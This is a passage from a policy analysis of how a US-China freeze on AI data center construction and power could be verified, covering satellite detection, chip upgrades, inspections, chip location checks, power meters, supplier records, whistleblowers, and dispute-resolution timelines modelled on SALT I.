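Some AI data centers lack some of the cooling equipment that usually identifies them from outside. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. The Galaxy campus has no conventional central chiller plant. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips run hotter, but those monitoring a freeze cannot count on that, especially if the rules give owners a reason to prefer such designs.

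The freeze's test of power and cooling avoids some of this difficulty, but monitors would still have trouble checking the limit of 20 kilowatts per rack, because outdoor equipment shows a building's total cooling capacity but not how many racks share it.

### How much of China's capacity is visible

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and had 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that coverage was 44 percent across 86 sites by September 2026. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

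The remaining half may also be visible from outside. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly omits those opened before 2024, and the rapid growth in its coverage suggests that its researchers had yet to examine many sites. But most of the database is still American, so the world figure probably overstates how much is known about China.

The method works reasonably well for the Chinese sites studied. Researchers put the cooling of four buildings at Horinger at 286 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report. They compared this with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. The three figures measure different things, but the comparison would probably have exposed a large error in the cooling estimate.

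Local documents also helped. Huawei held an official ceremony when it started work, and a local government announced that one of the buildings had passed a completion step. Epoch AI's figure for IT power depends on a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the area are occupied. Seventy-six percent of 286 megawatts is 217, almost exactly what Epoch AI projects for the four buildings. Without the report, its estimate could have been nearly a third higher.

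Less is known about other Chinese sites. Epoch AI says only that the chips at the 221-megawatt VNET campus are "possibly" ByteDance's, though who owns the chips matters less for a treaty that binds governments and not companies. A larger uncertainty is whether the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished and partly switched on a one-gigawatt data center, as reported. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* traces the claim to one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. If the claim is accurate, the site is comparable in size to the largest American ones.

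Any estimate based on public evidence also depends on builders having no strong reason for secrecy. Companies now advertise their projects to investors and customers. Under a freeze, a government that intended to cheat could stop publishing permits and discourage press reports, and analysts would lose many of their clues about where to look. They would still have the pictures, and a sudden lack of information about a region might attract attention.

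Small sites can be missed even in an open country. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* describes a project of about 40 megawatts whose early construction the company overlooked. Crews cleared the land in January 2026 and put up the first structures in June, but the site covered too little ground to meet the company's standard detection threshold. Analysts found the work when they went back through their archive. SynMax expects the site to open around the third quarter of 2027, so a monitor that made the same mistake would still have had about a year before the opening. But the project was twice the size of the freeze's threshold, so a monitor would also have to find smaller sites.

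Building a data center underground would hide its halls but not the excavation, and the site would still have to release its heat somewhere. Analysts might see the digging without knowing its purpose. On open ground, they have a good chance of noticing construction of a site of more than about 100 megawatts many months before its computers start. The public evidence is too limited to support the same confidence for sites of 20 to 100 megawatts.

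### Moves into existing buildings

If an owner relocates a data center by constructing a new building, satellites are as likely to see it as any other new site. An owner who moves the chips into an existing building skips most of the visible stages, such as clearing land, laying a foundation and putting up a steel frame.

The best-known conversion is Colossus, which xAI installed in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. xAI says the work took 122 days, a figure the investment firm BOND repeats in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Even if that figure leaves out some preparation, a monitor would have had about four months to notice the work, compared with 16 at Abilene.

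The conversion was visible from outside, because a factory's power and cooling are rarely enough for a large AI data center. By October 2025, three substations, rows of gas turbines, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers stood around the old building. An analyst who checked the factory regularly would have seen such equipment arrive. But detecting conversions this way requires watching every large industrial building with access to enough power, as well as looking for new buildings.

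Some factories already have part of what a data center needs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that the Foxconn plant chosen for a data center in Lordstown, Ohio, already has a connected substation. The owner would still need cooling equipment, which might be the only clear external sign of the change. If a factory already had a large cooling system, analysts might need thermal images to notice that it was giving off far more heat than before.

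Moving chips into a data center that is already running is harder still to detect. The site already has generators, a substation and cooling, and the delivery looks like an ordinary upgrade. Filling a half-empty hall would increase the heat it gives off, but so would using its existing chips more heavily.

The site that the chips left would also look much the same. Epoch AI's method estimates capacity from the cooling equipment outside, so if the chillers stayed in place, the estimate for the empty hall would not change until someone noticed that the fans had stopped. In the meantime, an analyst could count the same chips at both sites.

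## What outside observation would miss, and what could fill the gap

An owner who obeys a freeze on buildings and power can still gain computing capacity by replacing old chips with better ones, much as the Soviet Union put the larger SS-19 into silos it was allowed to keep. Satellite images probably wouldn't show the change, because the building, substation and cooling equipment can stay the same.

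### New chips in old buildings

A data center's computing capacity is its IT power multiplied by its computing capacity per megawatt. A freeze on power limits IT power but not capacity per megawatt.

By Epoch AI's figures, Abilene and New Carlisle, two of the largest American sites, get about 1,240 and 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, respectively. At Abilene's ratio, New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would support about 1.28 million H100-equivalents instead of 818,000, an increase of 57 percent with no new building or extra power.

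But Amazon builds its data centers around its own Trainium chips, while Abilene uses Nvidia's. To match Abilene's ratio, Amazon would have to buy Nvidia chips or develop a more efficient Trainium, and it might also have to rebuild its racks and cooling. The 57 percent is therefore the room for improvement, which Amazon may not achieve.

It is still large compared with what a freeze would prevent. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, New Carlisle should grow to 1,925 megawatts by 2028. Epoch AI projects that the site will then have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly 880,000 more than now. If a freeze held the site at its present power, better chips at Abilene's ratio would still add about 460,000 H100-equivalents, just over half of that increase.

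Huawei's Horinger site, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, could in principle add even more computing capacity without using more power. At Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, it would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. But American export controls restrict China's access to the most efficient chips, and Epoch AI does not expect Horinger to catch up soon. It projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts in early 2028, or about 400 per megawatt. A freeze on power would therefore constrain China more, since a Chinese site with these chips needs at least two and a half times as much electricity as Abilene for the same computing capacity. Beijing would have good reason to ask for a larger power allowance.

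AI chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years. If that continued, the same power could support 5.4 times as much computing capacity by the end of a five-year freeze. This is an upper estimate for most sites, because few owners would replace all their chips as soon as better ones came out.

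A freeze on power would still considerably slow the growth of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every 7 months and the record for power every 10, so capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold. Dividing the first by the second shows that capacity per megawatt has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which agrees well with the 40 percent estimate. If a freeze stopped the growth in power, the largest site's capacity might therefore grow about 40 percent a year instead of 230 percent.

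### Better algorithms on the same chips

Better algorithms let a data center do more without any change to its equipment. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. This is an average, and progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

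Because the future rate is so uncertain, the table below includes a slower and a faster rate as illustrations. It multiplies each by the 40 percent annual gain in energy efficiency to show how much more a site could do with the same power.

| Annual gain from algorithms | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 22 times | 170 times |
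| 3 times (estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 times | 74 times | 1,300 times |
| 4 times | 5.6 times | 180 times | 5,500 times |

The five-year figures are very uncertain. Past trends may not continue, and a freeze might itself slow the gains, because researchers need computing capacity to test new algorithms. But even the slower rate would undermine a freeze that lasted as long as the Interim Agreement was meant to.

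Scher and colleagues would limit these gains by banning some research. They think the ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Such an agreement would be far more intrusive than a freeze on construction, and satellites could not help monitor it.

### Smaller sites become more important

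As chips and algorithms improve, sites too small for the freeze to cover can do more. If capability grows 4.2 times a year, a 10-megawatt site could after about six months match what a 20-megawatt site could originally do. A 1-megawatt site could match it after a little over two years, and a 100-kilowatt site in less than four.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how detection gets harder as facilities get smaller. A 10-megawatt facility holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents and may fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling equipment that few buildings of that size would have. A 1-megawatt facility can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. A 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-meter container, and from outside, its cooling is indistinguishable from ordinary commercial air conditioning.

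Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. They are more optimistic than the Federation of American Scientists, and their evidence is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Testing the classifier on known data centers does not show how many false alarms it would raise in a search of all of China. They acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that if data centers were actively concealed, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

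Better photographs alone cannot address either chip replacement or small hidden sites. The other measures researchers have proposed differ in which of these problems they address and what they require of the host government.

| Measure | New chips at a listed site | An unlisted site | What the host government must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Only if the owner is honest | No | Collect owners' records and hand them over |
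| Inspections | Yes | Only if inspectors may go there | Admit foreign inspectors |
| Chip registry and location checks | Yes, for registered chips | Yes, for registered chips | Let chips answer outside servers, or hand over samples |
| Power meters | No, unless power use changes | Perhaps, through utility records | Admit the meters or open the records |
| Supplier records | Yes | Indirectly, through missing chips | Little for imported chips, a lot for domestic ones |
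| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Let staff speak to outsiders safely |

### Declarations

Each government could declare the location, IT power and chips of every large data center, and update the list when an owner changed something. This could begin almost at once. The United States already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from some foreign data centers that receive American chips under a special authorization (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

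A declaration provides a claim to check by other means, but it can't expose cheating by itself, because a cheating owner can leave out the new chips or the hidden site. An inspector who finds 60,000 chips in a hall learns much more if the owner declared 40,000. A false declaration is also harder to excuse afterwards as a misunderstanding. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations could give enough assurance, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

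### Inspections

Inspectors could check whether chips had been replaced by looking in the racks. Avellar and Grunewald describe how to do such an inspection for American export controls. The owner first sends an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. At the site, inspectors choose a random sample of chips, compare the serial numbers with the inventory, check that the equipment works, and take dated photographs.

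The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction *f* of the racks contains undeclared chips and inspectors open *n* racks at random, the chance of finding at least one such rack is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Inspectors would need to open 59 racks for a 95 percent chance if 5 percent of racks contain undeclared chips, and about 300 if 1 percent do. An owner would have to put undeclared chips in many racks to gain much capacity, and a small sample is likely to detect a violation that large.

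The formula assumes that inspectors recognize what they see. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and deceiving inspectors. They allegedly put non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, where the real ones should have been. The owner of a data center might similarly hide an upgrade by putting old labels on new servers. Inspectors could catch this by having a running chip identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than a label.

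Remote video would be less intrusive than a visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and UN inspectors used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. In a data center, staff could also carry a camera while an inspector told them which rack to open. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check as less effective than a visit, partly because an owner could replace the live video with an AI-generated fake. Unpredictable instructions and cameras that film each other make faking the video harder.

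Inspections of declared sites also cannot find undeclared ones. In the late 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed its secret weapons program. The agency later began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole. A data center agreement would need to give inspectors the right to visit suspicious undeclared sites, which is a much bigger request than the right to count chips at Abilene.

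### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and site. If an owner replaced the chips at a listed data center, the new ones would appear in the registry, and the parties could ask where the old ones had gone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Chips are closer to what an AI agreement is meant to control, and several small sites can increasingly work together on one training run.

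One way to check the registry is to inspect randomly chosen chips. Under the proposal that Avellar and Grunewald describe, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office, where staff would examine and return it. The burden on owners looks small, since technicians in one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips already replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. But the inspection mainly shows that the chip was in the right country, so it could reveal smuggling from Malaysia to China but not a move between two provinces. In a US-Chinese agreement, each government would also have to hand its companies' chips to the other's diplomats.

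A server at a known place can check a chip's location remotely. It sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can be at most about 400 kilometers away by fiber. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but making it seem much closer is difficult.

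An owner who extracted the chip's key could fake the chip's location by having another machine near the server answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. A faster fiber route or control of the server can also distort the result. The method doesn't work on chips in storage or in transit, and at a range of hundreds of kilometers it cannot tell two nearby campuses apart.

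Location checks are cheap, at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require the checks on exported chips. Huawei's chips would be a harder problem for a treaty. China would have to add the feature to them, and each country would have to trust it in the other's chips.

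### Power meters

A meter on the electricity supply to the computers would measure the power they use, which is what the proposed freeze limits. It could show that an owner had exceeded the permitted power or started up a building that was supposed to be empty, but it would not show that the owner had replaced the chips with better ones that used the same power.

The agreement would have to specify whether it limited capacity or actual use. At the typical average of 60 to 80 percent of capacity, Abilene would draw roughly 490 to 660 megawatts out of 824. If the limit were the site's capacity but inspectors looked only at average use, the owner could add equipment drawing another 160 to 330 megawatts before the average reached the limit. Peak readings and occasional inspections of the electrical equipment would help.

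Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a more ambitious use of meters. Sensors would estimate how much computation a site had carried out, and the total would have to match the owner's declaration. They think this could work on existing chips, but someone would first have to design suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures and solve several technical problems. A freeze on power needs only a power reading, so it could probably start sooner, though its meter would also need protection from tampering.

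Utility records might also help find hidden sites, because data centers use electricity at a steadier rate than most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use it steadily. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and a hidden data center could be mistaken for one. A site with its own generators might not appear in utility records at all.

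### Supplier records

The supply chain for AI chips depends on unusually few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A record of every chip that left these factories would reveal large purchases for a site that was supposed to stay unchanged. For imported chips, this monitoring would require little from the country that uses them, since the sellers have the records.

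It works less well for chips already sold. Epoch AI had identified which companies owned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents is about the capacity of Abilene. The missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners, but the count alone cannot show that.

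Researchers disagree about how well suppliers can track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking from factory to data center is technically sufficient today, with a halt to production as a last resort. Avellar and Grunewald think following every chip isn't feasible, because distributors sell to many small resellers around the world and documents are easy to forge. They differ mostly in their assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten set political obstacles aside and imagine an agreement that forbids most transfers, whereas Avellar and Grunewald describe the current market. An agreement that required manufacturers to deliver only to listed sites would remove many of the resellers, but it would be much broader than a construction freeze.

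China's own chips are the main exception to the argument for supplier records. Foreign sellers have no complete record of what Huawei makes and installs, so the United States would need access to Chinese factories or accept a large gap.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

The technicians who install new chips know about the replacement even if satellites can't detect it. An agreement could give them a confidential way to report it, protect them from punishment and perhaps pay them. It could also let the other side interview them. Baker and colleagues consider such programs relatively simple and close to ready, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective.

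The chance that someone will report a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 200 workers had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 20 workers, it would be 18 percent. A government that planned to cheat would choose a small, loyal crew and watch them closely, so the true figures could be much lower. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly point out that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer other traces.

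The host government would have to let its citizens report secrets to a foreign body, even when the reports were embarrassing. This may be the hardest condition to check, because receiving few reports could mean either that everyone was complying or that people were too afraid to report violations. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the host's permission, but other countries may not be able to verify what those agencies claim to have learned.

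### How ready these measures are, and what secrecy costs

Counting chips is much easier than proving what they compute, and a freeze on buildings and power needs only the easier kind of verification. Two assessments of readiness that seem to contradict each other can therefore both be right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but also cites a warning that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that rules on data center computations could not be verified if governments adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

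The disagreement over location checks is more serious. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective and think governments could introduce them in about a year. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would first need better protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues warn that people will probably be able to evade verification built into chips until there is substantial further research. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, which location checks can do even if some smugglers evade them. The other two groups are considering a government with large resources and a strong reason to cheat. For a freeze between the United States and China, the more pessimistic view seems the right basis for planning.

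The groups also differ on how to handle secrecy. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and consider the conflict between openness and security the central political problem for some agreements. They hope to reduce this conflict with special hardware and a jointly verified data center that could check computations without revealing them. Baker and colleagues also favor technology that protects confidential information, and want strict limits on what verifiers can learn.

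The measures that are ready now are thus mostly intrusive, and those that would best protect secrets need years of work. Data centers would keep growing while governments waited for them. The case for starting with inspectors is fairly strong for this freeze, because they would need to see chips, cables and cooling equipment but not code or models. Even so, a chip count would reveal a country's computing capacity, which some governments would also consider secret. Military data centers would be the hardest case, because exempting them would let owners move chips there, but neither army would want inspectors inside them.

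The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted more intrusive checks. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles, developed toward the end of the Cold War, helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. That treaty came fifteen years after SALT I, and a data center freeze would need such checks sooner.

### Whether a commission could settle disputes in time

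The Standing Consultative Commission would probably be too slow for data centers if it handled them the way the two governments handled the III-X silos. The governments took nearly four years to close the silo question, and the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI.

Abilene illustrates how much a data center could grow during such a dispute. It had no working capacity in late June 2025, about 250,000 H100-equivalents by December, 510,000 in May 2026 and roughly a million in November 2026. If a foreign government had challenged the site in June 2025, a dispute as long as the one over the silos would have ended in early 2029, more than two years after the whole campus was running.

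The delay did little harm in the 1970s, because the silos turned out to be for launch control. A similar delay would do much more harm if a data center really did violate a freeze. The violator could use it for months or years, and a model trained in that time would still exist after the owner shut the building down.

The silos took longer to resolve mainly because evidence of their use came only after they entered service. The commission's procedures mattered less, since the two sides dealt with the SA-5 radar within about three months. For a data center, such evidence would by definition come too late, which is another reason to base the rule on the power and cooling that a building is designed for. Inspectors could compare the construction plans with the electrical equipment on site before any chips arrived.

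Under a faster procedure, analysts might notice new foundations after two months, and their government might ask about them two weeks later. The other government would have 30 days to explain, and inspectors would then have 30 days to visit. The whole process would take about four and a half months. At a site like Abilene, where the foundation stage comes about a year before operation, that would leave more than seven months before the computers started up, but at a factory converted as quickly as Colossus, they would already be running.

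Deadlines alone are not enough for conversions. Work would also have to stop as soon as one government raised a formal question. SALT I offers a modest precedent: in 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to hold back new submarines until it had finished the overdue dismantling. That was easier because Moscow had already admitted the delay and the submarines belonged to its own navy. A private owner would lose money every week that work stopped, and would probably expect compensation if the complaint proved wrong.

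Governments could also abuse such a rule. The Soviet side sometimes raised questions mainly to balance American ones, and if complaints could halt construction, that habit would delay legal projects. The parties could limit each side to a few stop requests a year. False complaints would do limited damage in any case, because few large projects would be legal under a freeze, and most of those would be exempted buildings that owners were still finishing.

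The agreement would also need a shorter withdrawal period than SALT I, which required six months' notice. If an inspection confirmed a violation seven months before a site opened, the other side could not withdraw until about one month before the new computers started. It would then need another year or more to build its own new data center.
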